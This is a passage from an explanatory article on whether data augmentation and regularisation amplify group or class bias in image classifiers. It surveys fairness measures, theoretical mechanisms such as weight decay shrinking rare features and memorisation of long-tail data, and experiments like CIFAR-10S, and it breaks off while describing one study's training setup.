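# Do data augmentation and regularisation make image classifiers more biased?

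## What the question means and how bias is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cat", "smiling" or "malignant", to a picture. Engineers build one by training a neural network on a large set of pictures that people have already labelled, and they use a few standard techniques to make it work on new pictures. Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of the pictures. Regularisation keeps the network from fitting the training pictures too closely. Both usually raise average accuracy, but an average can hide uneven results. Researchers have therefore asked whether these techniques make a classifier rely more on links between a label and a group of people, or widen gaps in accuracy between groups or between kinds of object.

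The answer depends on the technique, the data and the measure. Hassanpour, Zarei and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Generalization Techniques on the Interplay Among Privacy, Utility*, introduced a link between colour and label in a set of small photographs. They found that a classifier's predictions became more skewed as they added techniques and its accuracy rose. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, found that amplification was lowest at a moderate strength of regularisation and higher when regularisation was weaker or stronger. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, used seven datasets, most of them pictures of people or skin lesions. They found that augmentation often improved accuracy and fairness together, and that the strength of weight decay, the most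 common regulariser, mattered less than other training choices. These results can all be true, partly because the three teams measured different things.

### Training, overfitting and the techniques against it

In *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan define a classifier as a function that guesses an unknown label from what we observe (here, pixels). Its accuracy is the probability that the guess is right. Training searches for a good function by adjusting the network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to an image. The parameters start at random values. The training program feeds the network a small batch of images, computes a loss (a penalty that grows as the predictions move away from the true labels), changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats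 with the next batch. Hall and colleagues used batches of 128 images and went through the training set 500 times.

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all training examples without regard to groups. A group with 5% of the images therefore contributes about 5% of the terms in the average.

Modern networks have far more parameters than training examples. In *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization*, Hernández-García and König (2018) trained a network with about 36.5 million parameters on 50,000 small photographs. A network that large can reach almost zero training loss by memorising incidental details of particular pictures, which do not help it classify new ones. This is called overfitting, and it makes accuracy higher on the training images than on unseen images. A generalisation technique is any training choice made to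 raise accuracy on unseen data, and most work by making memorisation harder.

Weight decay, or L2 regularisation, does it by changing what the training program minimises:

average loss + λ × (sum of the squared parameters)

The engineer sets λ. Large parameters let a network react sharply to small details of an image. The added term raises the loss when parameters are large, so training keeps a parameter large only where this lowers the rest of the loss by more than the term adds. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's internal units at each training step, which stops any prediction from depending on a single unit. Early stopping requires no change to the network. The engineer holds back some labelled images, checks accuracy on them during training, and stops when it no longer improves.

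Data augmentation alters the training images. A random resized crop cuts out a random part of an image and enlarges it to full size. Allowing smaller crops makes the augmentation stronger, and a crop that covers a tenth of a photograph of a car may show only a wheel. Colour jitter randomly shifts brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. RandAugment picks a few operations at random from a fixed list (rotating, shearing, changing the contrast and so on) and applies them at a strength the engineer chooses. Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportion, so a blend of 70% cat picture and 30% dog picture is labelled "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog".

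Except for mixup, these methods keep the original label on the assumption that it is still correct. An augmentation is label-preserving if it leaves enough in the image for that assumption to hold. For example, a light crop of a car is label-preserving, but a crop that shows only a wheel may not be.

Hernández-García and König trained three network designs with and without weight decay and dropout, and with no, light or heavier augmentation. Weight decay and dropout together improved accuracy by 3.02% on average relative to a network with none of these techniques, excluding one network whose accuracy fell by about 6%. Light augmentation alone, which only flipped the images and shifted them by up to a tenth of their size, improved it by 8.46%. The researchers attribute the larger gain to the human knowledge augmentation adds about which changes leave the label the same, while weight decay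 and dropout restrict the network without such knowledge.

That knowledge matters for bias as well as accuracy. Using colour jitter means deciding that colour should count for little, which is sensible for cars but much less obviously so for skin lesions. The features that weight decay suppresses depend on the data, because using it involves no such decision.

### Statistical bias is a different subject

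Statistics textbooks often state that regularisation increases bias, but they mean statistical bias, which is different from the bias in this question. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) describe statistical bias as systematic distortion, in contrast to random error, which balances out on average. They distinguish it from systemic bias, in which institutions' practices favour some social groups and disadvantage others.

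A one-parameter example shows why weight decay adds statistical bias. Suppose we estimate a quantity w from noisy measurements by minimising the average squared error plus λw². The estimate is then the mean of the measurements divided by (1 + λ). If the true value is 11 and λ is 0.1, the estimate averages 10 over repeated samples, which is 1 too low. Its variance, however, is about 17% lower than it would be without weight decay. People use weight decay because this reduction in variance can outweigh the bias when measurements are few and noisy.

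That calculation does not distinguish between groups. Systematic error can be larger for one group than for another, and Schwartz and colleagues list both overfitting and underfitting among the sources of statistical bias in AI. Experiments are needed to find out whether the error is uneven. From here on, "bias" means bias between groups or classes.

### Classes and groups

A class is what the classifier has to predict. A group is a set of images that share an attribute the classifier doesn't have to predict, such as the sex or skin type of the person shown. The same attribute can be the class in one task and define the groups in another. Tan and colleagues, for example, use sex as the class and race to define the groups on the face dataset UTKFace. On FairFace, another face dataset, ethnicity is the class and sex defines the groups.

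Groups need not be people. In *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They turned 95% of the training images grey in five classes and 5% in the other five. The groups are the colour and grey images, and the link between colour and object is a bias they introduced on purpose. The researchers concede that the analogy with gender is limited, since grey and colour do not overlap and a simple formula turns one into the other. But the experimenter knows exactly how strong the link is and that it is irrelevant to the task.

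Accuracy gaps between classes are different from accuracy gaps between demographic groups. If stronger cropping makes a classifier better at recognising zebras and worse at recognising teacups, that alone doesn't disadvantage any demographic group. It raises a question of fairness between people only when the classes correlate with groups of people, for instance because most of the teacup images come from homes in one country.

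### Three meanings of "amplify"

The oldest usage in this literature compares a classifier's predictions with its training data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied a model that predicts what is happening in a picture and who is doing it. Women were the cooks in about 66% of the training images of cooking and in about 84% of the images for which the model predicted cooking, so the model amplified an existing imbalance. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) points out that this notion does not depend on parity: a model that reproduced the 66% exactly would have zero amplification. Hall and colleagues warn that zero amplification does not make the predictions unbiased.

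Testing whether augmentation or regularisation makes a classifier more biased requires comparing a model trained with the technique to one trained the same way without it. Zhao and colleagues' well-known result does not provide this comparison. They trained their object classifier with weight decay and compared its output with the data, so weight decay may have increased or reduced the amplification they found.

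People outside the field usually take "more biased" to mean simply that a group ends up worse off than before. Tan and colleagues formalise this as a no-harm condition, which requires every group's expected loss to be no higher under the new method than under ordinary training.

A small table of invented accuracies shows how the last two comparisons come apart.

| Training | Group A | Group B | Gap between groups | Accuracy on the worse-off group |
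|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the technique | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 60% |
| With technique P | 95% | 70% | 25 points | 70% |
| With technique Q | 65% | 55% | 10 points | 55% |

Technique P helps everyone even though it widens the gap, while Technique Q halves the gap but hurts everyone. Tan and colleagues call Q's outcome "degradation" and consider it undesirable however equal the groups become. A person in group B should prefer P, unless what matters is B's standing relative to A, as when the classifier is used to allocate a limited number of places.

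The same thing happens in real results. When Hassanpour and colleagues applied their full set of techniques to the colour-skewed photographs, the bias score rose from 0.01 to 0.09, a ninefold amplification relative to the untreated model. But accuracy also rose for both groups, from 67.3% to 86.8% on colour test images and from 65.8% to 85.1% on grey ones. The training data, in which 95% of each class belongs to one group, would score 0.45 on the same scale, so the final model was far less skewed than the data it learned from.

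### Measures that compare groups

The group gap is the difference in accuracy between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. A technique that raises it has helped that group, even if the gap has widened. Both measures need only a count of right and wrong answers in each group, so they are easy to understand but don't distinguish between kinds of mistake.

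Demographic parity holds when the classifier gives each label at the same rate in every group. Equalised odds holds when, among images with the same true label, the classifier gives each label at the same rate in every group. For a yes-or-no label, equalised odds means that every group has the same true positive rate (the share of real cases the classifier finds) and the same false positive rate (the share of non-cases it wrongly flags).

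Suppose a classifier for wavy hair is tested on 100 women and 100 men, half of each with wavy hair. It flags all 50 wavy-haired women, 10 straight-haired women, 40 wavy-haired men and no straight-haired men. It is right for 90% of each group, so the group gap is zero, even though its errors are all false positives for women and all false negatives for men. It flags 60% of women and 40% of men, which breaks demographic parity by 20 points. It also violates equalised odds, because the true positive rates are 100% for women and 80% for men, and the false positive rates are 20% and 0%.

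The measures can also disagree when a classifier makes no mistakes. If 40% of the women and 20% of the men had wavy hair, a perfect classifier would satisfy equalised odds but miss demographic parity by 20 percentage points. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) points out that a perfect classifier always has zero bias amplification but cannot satisfy demographic parity whenever the groups differ in how often the label applies.

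### Two formulas for bias amplification

For planted bias in colour, Hassanpour and colleagues took over a score that Wang and colleagues had used. The test set contains every image twice, once in colour and once in grey, so a classifier that ignored colour would assign equal numbers of each to every class. For each class, count the grey and the colour test images that the classifier puts there, and compute

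max(grey, colour) / (grey + colour) − 0.5

then average over the classes. If the classifier labels 600 colour images and 400 grey ones as "truck", the truck class scores 600/1000 − 0.5 = 0.1. The score runs from 0, no skew, to 0.5, where every class receives images of one kind only.

The skew score can detect a bias that the group gap misses. In the colour-skewed data, five classes appear mostly in colour and five mostly in grey, so a classifier that has learned this link over-predicts the first five on colour images and the other five on grey images. These errors are symmetric, so accuracy is about equal on colour and grey images. In Wang and colleagues' results, an ordinary classifier reached 89.0% accuracy on colour images and 88.0% on grey, with a skew score of 0.074. A version they trained to hide the colour information reached 83.8% and 83.9%. It had almost no group gap, but its skew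 score was 0.101, which indicates more bias than in the ordinary classifier.

The score is calculated without the true labels, so it can be low even for an inaccurate classifier. The formula also always uses the larger count, so chance imbalances raise the average instead of cancelling out.

For real photographs the groups are seldom balanced, and the reference has to be the actual share of each group. On CelebA, a large set of celebrity portraits with labels such as "smiling", the formula for an attribute is

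women's share of the images that the classifier marks as having it − women's share of the images that really have it

If 800 women and 200 men in the test set have the attribute, and the classifier marks 850 women and 150 men as having it, the result is 0.85 − 0.80 = +0.05. Zero means the classifier reproduces the existing imbalance, and a negative value means it reduces that imbalance. On a balanced test set the true share is 0.5 and the two formulas agree except for the sign. Both give 0.1 for the hair classifier above.

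For attributes that are more common in men, Wang and colleagues use men's share instead of women's, so a positive number always means exaggeration. The formula printed by Hassanpour and colleagues always uses women's share. Under that formula, a classifier that cut women's share of a mostly male attribute from 0.20 to 0.15 would score −0.05, though it exaggerated the imbalance as much as one that scored +0.05 on a mostly female attribute. The two scores would cancel out in an average over attributes. The formula also compares only shares, not totals, so a classifier that marked 425 women and 75 men would get the same +0.05 even though it missed at least half of the real cases.

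Whether an object is more common with men depends on the comparison. In the photographs that Zhao and colleagues used, men appear in 56% of the pictures with an oven, so a rule that looks for a share above half links ovens with men. But men appear in about 71% of the pictures overall, so women are more common in pictures with an oven than in the rest. When the model exaggerated this link between ovens and women, Zhao and colleagues' measure, which uses the one-half rule, recorded a negative amplification of 0.10.

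Wang and Russakovsky proposed a directional measure to fix this, and Hall and colleagues used it in their experiments on weight decay. It first tests whether a label and a group occur together more often than expected by chance, then measures how far the classifier changes the rate of the label within the group. If 75% of the women in a test set are painting and the classifier predicts painting for 85% of them, women contribute +0.10. If 25% of the men are painting and the classifier predicts it for 20%, men contribute +0.05, because under-predicting a label that is already less common in a group than expected by chance also strengthens the link. The average of the two contributions is 0.075.

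Even this measure returns zero when label and group are exactly balanced, but a classifier trained on balanced data can still be biased. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, imagine cooking photographs with equal numbers of women and men, in which most of the women wear hairnets and most of the men do not. A classifier that learns to use hairnets will treat the sexes differently, even though the labels are uncorrelated with sex. To detect this, researchers measure leakage by training a second model to guess the person's sex from the classifier's predictions alone. They compare its success with that of a model that guesses from the true labels, which they first corrupt at random until they are as inaccurate as the classifier. Any excess is amplification. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) uses a version of this method and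 argues that it is better than comparing accuracy because it captures what a model has learned, not just how often it is right.

Tokas and colleagues would also judge a change in bias by its starting point. They divide the change by the sum of the bias values before and after it. A rise from 0 to 0.05 then scores 1, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 scores about 0.03, although both are rises of 0.05. They chose this measure because they think a model that introduces bias into clean data is more worrying. This is a value judgement, and someone could reasonably think that a bias of 0.95 is worse than 0.05 wherever it came from.

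### Thresholds and luck

A classifier usually produces a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold sets how high the score must be to count as a "yes". Wang and Russakovsky re-examined Zhao and colleagues' object classifier, which had a bias amplification of 0.040, and found that it predicted "man" for 75.6% of images when the true figure was 71.2%. When they adjusted the threshold so that the two rates matched, amplification fell to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' purpose-built correction had reduced it only to 0.021. A generalisation technique that changes a network's confidence could change the measured bias just by moving scores across the threshold, so a comparison with and without the technique should set the threshold separately for each model.

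Two training runs that differ only in their random starting values tend to reach nearly the same accuracy but can differ considerably in bias. When Wang and Russakovsky trained three network designs five times each on face images, the designs ranked consistently by accuracy, but their ranges for bias amplification overlapped too much to show which design was fairer. Of the 48 recent fairness papers they reviewed, 25 reported a fairness measure without error bars. Hassanpour and colleagues ran each of their experiments five times and reported the median. A change of 0.01 or 0.02 from a single run is weak evidence that a technique had any effect.

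## Theory: how a technique can help on average and hurt a minority

Engineers usually set the strength of a generalisation technique by trying several values and keeping the one with the best average accuracy on held-back images. A group that makes up 5% of the images has little effect on that average, so the chosen value can be bad for the group. Theorists have described several ways this can happen. Weight decay can shrink the parameters a minority group depends on, augmentation can give its images the wrong labels, limits on memorising can stop the model from learning the group's rare examples, and training can end before the model has learned to classify the group. Each account relies on assumptions that real classifiers only partly meet.

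### Weight decay shrinks rare features most

Averaged over possible training sets, a model's squared error on new data is the sum of the label noise, the squared statistical bias and the variance. Regularisation increases the bias to reduce the variance. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, point out that the added bias need not be spread evenly across classes. It need not be spread evenly across groups either.

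They also show that minimising the loss plus weight decay has the same solution as minimising the loss alone under a cap on the sum of the squared parameters. Under this cap, a large parameter for one feature leaves less for the others, so training gives the largest parameters to the features that lower the average loss most. A feature that matters in only one image out of twenty usually lowers the average loss too little to get a large parameter.

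Ridge regression, the simplest model with weight decay, makes the effect easy to calculate. It predicts a number as a weighted sum of features, and its loss is the average squared error plus a weight-decay term with strength λ. In an invented example, the training set has 50 examples from a minority and 950 from a majority, and the noise in the labels has a variance of 1. One feature equals 1 for the minority and 0 for the majority, another equals 1 for the majority and 0 for the minority, and both have a true weight of 1. Another 500 features vary across all examples, with an average square of 1 and a true weight of 0. The features are orthogonal in the training data, so ridge regression in effect estimates each weight separately.

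For a feature active in a share p of the examples, the chosen weight w minimises

p × (w − m)² + λ × w²

where m is the estimate without a penalty. The solution is w = m × p / (p + λ). The penalty is equally strong for every feature, but a feature that is seldom active has less data to set against it. With λ = 0.05, the majority's feature keeps 95% of its weight and the minority's keeps 50%.

Since m has a variance of 1/(1,000p), the expected squared error of a weight whose true value is 1 comes to

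(λ / (p + λ))² + (p / (p + λ))² / (1,000p)

that is, squared bias plus variance. Without a penalty the minority's weight has an error of 0.020, all of it variance. The penalty cuts the variance to 0.005 but adds a squared bias of 0.25. Meanwhile the 500 irrelevant weights, which ought to be zero, benefit from shrinking, and their combined error falls from 0.500 to 0.454. Adding up the features active in each group gives these totals, which leave out the noise in the labels:

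| Expected squared error | No penalty | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over everyone | 0.502 | 0.470 |
| Majority | 0.501 | 0.457 |
| Minority | 0.520 | 0.709 |

Reducing the noise from irrelevant features lowers each group's error by about 0.046, but regularisation also adds 0.002 to the majority's error and 0.235 to the minority's. An engineer who looked only at the average error would increase λ further, because the average keeps falling until λ reaches about 0.47. At that point the average error is 0.377, and the minority's error has doubled to 1.05.

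The result depends on the two groups needing different features. If a single feature predicted the label for everyone, it would be active in all 1,000 examples and keep 95% of its weight in both groups. Pictures of different groups of people have much in common, so the example probably exaggerates what weight decay does to a face classifier.

### An augmentation can attach the wrong label

An augmentation that is not label-preserving can introduce bias more directly. Balestriero and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. Write y for the label of a training image x, T(x) for a randomly altered copy, f* for the function that gives every image its correct label, and f for the trained model. Their Theorem 1 is that if, over the training set,

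average of (y − f*(T(x)))² > 0 and average of (y − f(T(x)))² = 0

then f is biased, meaning that it differs from f*. In words: some alterations change the correct label, and the model nevertheless fits every altered copy with the old one. The three researchers call this bias irreducible, because it arises whatever the training set. Collecting more images and altering them in the same way would not remove it.

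The proof assumes that every alteration has an inverse and that two alterations in a row amount to a single one, as with rotations. Images then fall into families in which an alteration can turn any member into any other, and the total distance between f and f* is a sum over these families. Leaving out the families without a training image cannot increase the sum. In each remaining family, f must give all the altered copies the same label because its training error is zero. But the correct label varies within at least one of these families, so f and f* differ there and the sum is above zero.

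The proof as written does not cover cropping, the augmentation that the researchers studied most, because cropping discards pixels and so has no inverse. This gap is small, because fitting one wrongly labelled copy is enough to make f differ from f*.

The theorem's condition of zero training error is more restrictive. Suppose a crop from a photograph of a car and another from a photograph of a bicycle show the same bare pavement. No function can give one picture two labels, so zero training error is impossible and the theorem no longer applies, but a similar effect still occurs. If three quarters of the pavement crops come from car photographs, the squared loss is lowest when the model outputs 0.75 for car and 0.25 for bicycle, which puts bicycles at a disadvantage because they are rarer.

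The theorem applies to errors on the altered copies and does not establish how much harm this does on ordinary test images. A model that mistakes a patch of pavement for a car may still classify every whole car and every whole bicycle correctly.

The theorem also does not deal with classes or groups. Showing bias against a particular class or group requires the further premise that the same alteration preserves the label for some and not for others. Balestriero and colleagues support this premise for classes with tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some classes stayed recognisable in crops of 8% of the image, while others started to become harder to recognise at about half. A hypothetical example for groups of people is a rash whose correct diagnosis depends on redness in patients with one skin type and on texture in patients with another. Strong colour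 jitter would destroy the evidence for the first set of patients only, however many of them the dataset contained.

The argument applies only partly to mixup, because mixup changes the label along with the image. Augmentations that keep the label correct can still do harm. Balestriero and colleagues cite Raghunathan and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that a model fitted to the original data plus correctly labelled altered copies can have a larger error than one fitted to the original data alone. They also cite 2020 work by Xu and colleagues, in which applying one random augmentation policy to all images worsened an existing bias in the data.

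### Rare subpopulations need memorising

Most people regard memorising as the fault that regularisation corrects. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that on many real datasets a classifier cannot reach the best possible accuracy without it. He defines how far a model memorises a training example as

(chance that training on all the data yields a model that gives the example its label) − (the same chance when training leaves that example out)

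A value near 1 means that the model gets the example right only because it saw it in training.

His argument starts with the subpopulations that make up a class. "Bird" covers many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky, and each combination is a subpopulation. A few are common and a great many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. In a training set of n images, some subpopulations therefore appear exactly once. If such a subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all future images, learning its label from that one example lowers the error by an amount on the order of 1/n. If it is a far rarer outlier, learning it gains almost nothing. One example isn't enough to tell the two cases apart, so the best policy is to memorise both.

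Feldman's main theorem puts a price on doing otherwise. In a simplified form that counts only the subpopulations seen once,

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of once-seen examples that the model still gets wrong)

where τ is the frequency one should expect of a subpopulation that has turned up once in n draws. He works out a case with 50,000 subpopulations, 50,000 examples and frequencies that follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. There τ is about 0.47/n. About 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind, and a model that fails to fit them ends up about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable error, which is about 15% with ten classes.

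Regularisation limits memorising. A network has to become more complex to fit a label that the rest of the data does not predict, and fitting a single odd image may lower the loss by less than the penalty on that complexity. Feldman calculates the effect of applying a limit of one half to every example when the data come from two groups, each with its own 5,000 subpopulations. One group supplies 50,000 examples and the other 10,000. The limit adds about 0.015 to the larger group's error and about 0.035 to the smaller group's. In a second calculation both groups supply 50,000 examples, but one has 25,000 subpopulations instead of 5,000. The limit adds 0.031 to the more varied group's error, about twice as much as it adds to the other's, even though the groups are the same size.

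These are differences in absolute error. Relative to each group's lowest achievable error, the error grows by 83% for the larger group (from 0.018) and by 31% for the smaller group (from 0.113). A study that reported relative changes could present the same calculation as harm to the majority.

The theory needs two further conditions. First, in the version for realistic data, learning one example must carry over to the rest of its subpopulation, which Feldman proves for a type of linear classifier and considers likely for deep networks. Second, the label of a rare example must be hard to predict from the other data. The second condition is doubtful for groups of people. If a smile looks much the same in every group, a network can recognise smiles in a small group from what it learned on a large one, and limiting memorisation reduces accuracy on the small group only slightly.

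Regularisers at the strengths people use may not restrict memorising at all. Feldman notes that standard networks reach over 90% training accuracy on ImageNet even when all its labels are replaced with random ones, and he concludes that the regularisation in use is too weak to prevent memorising. He also discusses a 2017 comparison in which almost all the regularisers still allowed near-perfect training accuracy. By his theorem, a regulariser adds nothing to the lower bound on error if the model still fits every training label. The argument therefore applies more to strong regularisation, and to privacy methods designed to limit memorising, than to light weight decay.

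The evidence that memorised images matter is stronger than the evidence that regularisation prevents models from memorising them. In follow-up experiments, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found many pairs of similar, unusual images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where removing the training image lowered accuracy on the test image. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds support from language data, but warns that memorising can do harm when many labels are wrong and says it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of rare features.

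### The majority steers gradient descent

Feldman's theorem compares finished models, whereas *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) follows a model through training. The paper splits the average loss into a majority part L₁ and a minority part L₀, each the sum of the losses on that group's examples divided by the total number of examples. When the minority is small, L₀ is small too and has little influence on the direction in which training moves the parameters.

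Training comes to rest where the slope of the loss is zero. Bachoc and colleagues call a resting point of L₁ alone a stereotypical predictor, because it ignores the minority's data, and a resting point of the full loss a representative predictor. They first show that these predictors come in pairs, one of each kind, that lie close together. The proof requires smooth losses, a majority loss with a curvature of at least δ around its resting points, and a minority loss whose slope and curvature never exceed a small number τ (unrelated to Feldman's τ). The two predictors in a pair are then at most 4τ/δ apart. This distance shrinks as the minority gets smaller or its members become more alike.

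The second finding is that, at almost all parameter settings, a step that lowers the full loss also lowers the majority's loss. The exceptions all lie within a distance of 2τ/δ of a stereotypical predictor. A network that starts from random values will therefore normally spend most of its training learning the majority. In the small exceptional regions, training does improve the minority's results, but slowly, because the gradients are tiny.

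From this follows a lower bound on the extra training needed. Consider an unlucky run that passes through a stereotypical predictor. To reduce its remaining distance to the representative one to a fraction ε, it needs a further time of at least

(1/Λ) × log(1/ε)

where Λ is the largest curvature of the loss. Bachoc and colleagues illustrate the bound with a single parameter x, a majority loss of x²/2 and a minority loss of 0.01 × (x − c)²/2. The majority's best value is 0 and the minority's is c. With a step size of 0.01 and a start at −2c, training takes about 525 steps to reach 0, and about 450 more to cover 99% of the distance from there to the representative predictor. That predictor is at roughly c/100. The name may promise too much: a model this small has taken the minority's data into account and still serves the minority badly. A large network has more room to satisfy both groups.

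The researchers measured a "catch-up overcost", the extra training time the minority needs to reach a given accuracy, as a percentage of the time the whole training set needs. On CIFAR-10 they cut one of the ten classes from 5,000 images to 50. With ResNet-18, a standard network, the overcost at 90% accuracy was 292%, so the rare class needed almost four times as many passes through the data as the whole training set did. Accuracy on the rare class stayed near zero for about the first 60 passes. The overcost fell to 164% with 500 images in the rare class, 113% with 1,500 and zero with 4,000. Larger networks generally had smaller overcosts.

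Two further datasets were already imbalanced. The overcost was 45% for the bluish images that made up 3% of a satellite dataset, and 416% for the high-income women who made up 3% of a census dataset. The two predictors were also close in practice. On a two-class version of CIFAR with a 3% minority, their parameters differed by only 0.6% of their overall size, and getting from one to the other took 469 passes.

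None of these experiments varied augmentation or weight decay, and the overcosts refer mainly to accuracy on the training images, so they measure when a network fits the minority, not how well it classifies new minority images. They still matter here because an engineer who stops training when average accuracy levels off may stop during the catch-up phase. Bachoc and colleagues warn that early stopping and undersized models tend to produce stereotypical predictors.

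A group can lose out for reasons other than having a small share of the data. *Bias-inducing geometries* (Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues, 2025) uses methods from statistical physics to solve a model of two unequal groups. Each group is a bell-shaped cloud of points in many dimensions, with its own linear rule for the correct labels. One linear classifier with weight decay learns from both groups. As the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion, the classifier's accuracy in each group approaches a value given by a short set of equations. The derivation is not fully rigorous, but simulations matched its predictions.

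They found that accuracy can differ between groups even when both follow the same rule and a single classifier could in principle classify everyone correctly. This happens when group and label correlate and data are scarce, because the classifier overfits to the larger group. More data shrinks the gap. Accuracy can also differ between groups of equal size, because a group whose members vary less needs fewer examples. In some settings, a group with 10% of the data had the higher accuracy.

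Training on the majority's data can also help the minority. When the two rules were similar and the dataset was not too small, the smaller group did better under a classifier trained on everyone than under one trained only on its own data, an effect called positive transfer. Bachoc and colleagues treat the majority's influence on training as a source of delay, but it can also supply features that the classifier could not learn from the minority's few examples. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues reproduced the basic effect of unequal group sizes on 20,000 celebrity portraits, with lipstick defining the groups and wavy hair as the label. They acknowledge that their model is extremely simple compared with real data and networks. In analysing the sources of bias, they vary the data but not the strength of the penalty.

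### The same penalty can also help the minority

A technique that reduces overfitting might narrow a gap that overfitting causes. The ridge example shows this when the dataset is small enough. Suppose there are n examples in total, with the minority's share still 5% and λ still 0.05. The expected squared error of the minority's weight is then 20/n without the penalty and 0.25 + 5/n with it. The penalised estimate is better when n is below 60, which means fewer than three minority examples. With 40 examples, two of them from the minority, the penalty reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.375. This comparison covers only the minority's weight, because 500 features cannot be orthogonal with so few examples. The threshold rises in proportion to the variance of the label noise, so with a variance of 20 the penalty would help the minority's weight even at 1,000 examples.

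The strength of the penalty also matters. In the original example, with 1,000 examples and all the irrelevant features, any λ below about 0.005 lowers total error for both the minority and the majority. The minority's error falls only slightly, from 0.520 to 0.518 at λ = 0.002. An engineer could therefore use weight decay without hurting the minority, but not by choosing the λ that minimises average error.

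Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, found a change of direction in a more realistic version of ridge regression, which imitates a simple neural network and lets the number of parameters vary. They measure amplification against separate models for each group, rather than against the training data or a model without the technique. They divide the gap in test error between two groups under one shared model by the gap when each group has its own model, and a ratio above 1 counts as amplification.

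With a very strong penalty, the ratio was close to 1 whatever the model's size. As the penalty weakened, the ratio generally rose above 1 in models with more parameters than training examples and fell below 1 in models with fewer. Stronger weight decay would thus reduce amplification in the larger models but undo a benefit of shared training in the smaller ones. When the numbers of parameters and training examples were nearly equal, weakening the penalty first lowered the ratio and then raised it, so an intermediate strength was best. Hall and colleagues also found the least amplification at a moderate strength of regularisation, although they used a different measure.

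These calculations also complicate the advice to train for longer. In simple linear models, training for a time t has roughly the effect of a penalty of 1/t, so Subramonian and colleagues can treat early stopping as a strong penalty. In their larger models, longer training increased amplification, whereas Bachoc and colleagues recommend longer training to help the minority. The two results are compatible, because a large network may fit the minority's training images using cues that do not carry over to new ones. When Bachoc and colleagues give this advice, they also warn about spurious correlations in large models.

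Subramonian and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits coloured red or green at random, after giving wrong labels to 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. When they trained a separate network for each colour, the green one did much worse. A single network trained on both colours had a much smaller gap between them, because what it learned from the cleaner red digits also helped it classify the green ones. Their theory had predicted this, even though it assumes linear models and bell-shaped data, but they caution that some mechanisms may differ in nonlinear networks.

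Theory shows that a generalisation technique can raise average accuracy while hurting a minority. Whether it helps or hurts the minority depends on how many examples the minority has, how noisy their labels are, how much the groups have in common, and how strong the technique is relative to the size of the model. Engineers rarely know these quantities in advance for a real image dataset, so they have to train the model with and without the technique and compare the results for each group.

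## Adding techniques one by one to classifiers trained on colour-skewed images

Hassanpour and colleagues (December 2024) trained a basic classifier on images in which colour had been deliberately linked to the label. They then added six techniques one after another, measuring after each addition how far colour skewed the predictions. Skew and accuracy both rose, but the starting classifier was so weak that it may hardly have learned the link between colour and label.

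### Pictures in which colour goes with the label

The main dataset was CIFAR-10S, Wang and colleagues' version of CIFAR-10 in which five classes are 95% colour and five are 95% grey. Of the 5,000 training pictures in each class, only 250 have the rarer colouring. Colour and grey pictures are equally common overall, but some combinations of class and colouring are rare, such as a grey picture from a mostly-colour class. The test set has 10,000 pictures, each in both a colour and a grey version. Hassanpour and colleagues built CIFAR-100S in the same way from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 500 training pictures each, so only 25 training pictures per class have the rarer colouring.

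During training, knowing whether a picture is in colour or grey narrows ten possible classes down to five, which include the right one 95% of the time. On the test pictures, they include it only half the time. Wang and colleagues measured how much relying on this hint reduces accuracy. On colour test pictures, a classifier trained only on grey pictures got 93.0% right, compared with 89.0% for one trained on the skewed set and 95.1% for one trained only on colour pictures. The skewed set contains more information than the all-grey one, but it produced a worse classifier because the network tended to assign colour pictures to the five mostly-colour classes.

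### The six techniques

Hassanpour and colleagues took five of the techniques, and the order in which to add them, from *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022). De and colleagues wanted to improve differentially private training, which limits and obscures each picture's influence on the parameters. Hassanpour and colleagues added a sixth technique and ran the sequence twice, once with differential privacy and once without.

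The first technique is group normalisation. Each layer of an image network produces many channels, each a map of where a certain pattern occurs in the picture. Normalisation shifts and rescales the channels' values into a range where training works well. The usual method, batch normalisation, calculates the rescaling from all the pictures in a batch, so one picture's output depends on the others. Private training does not allow this dependence. Group normalisation calculates the rescaling from groups of channels within a single picture.

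The researchers next tuned the batch size, trying sizes from 8 to 128 for ordinary training and choosing 32 for CIFAR-10S. They used 4,096 for private training because the noise that protects privacy matters less when the program averages over more images.

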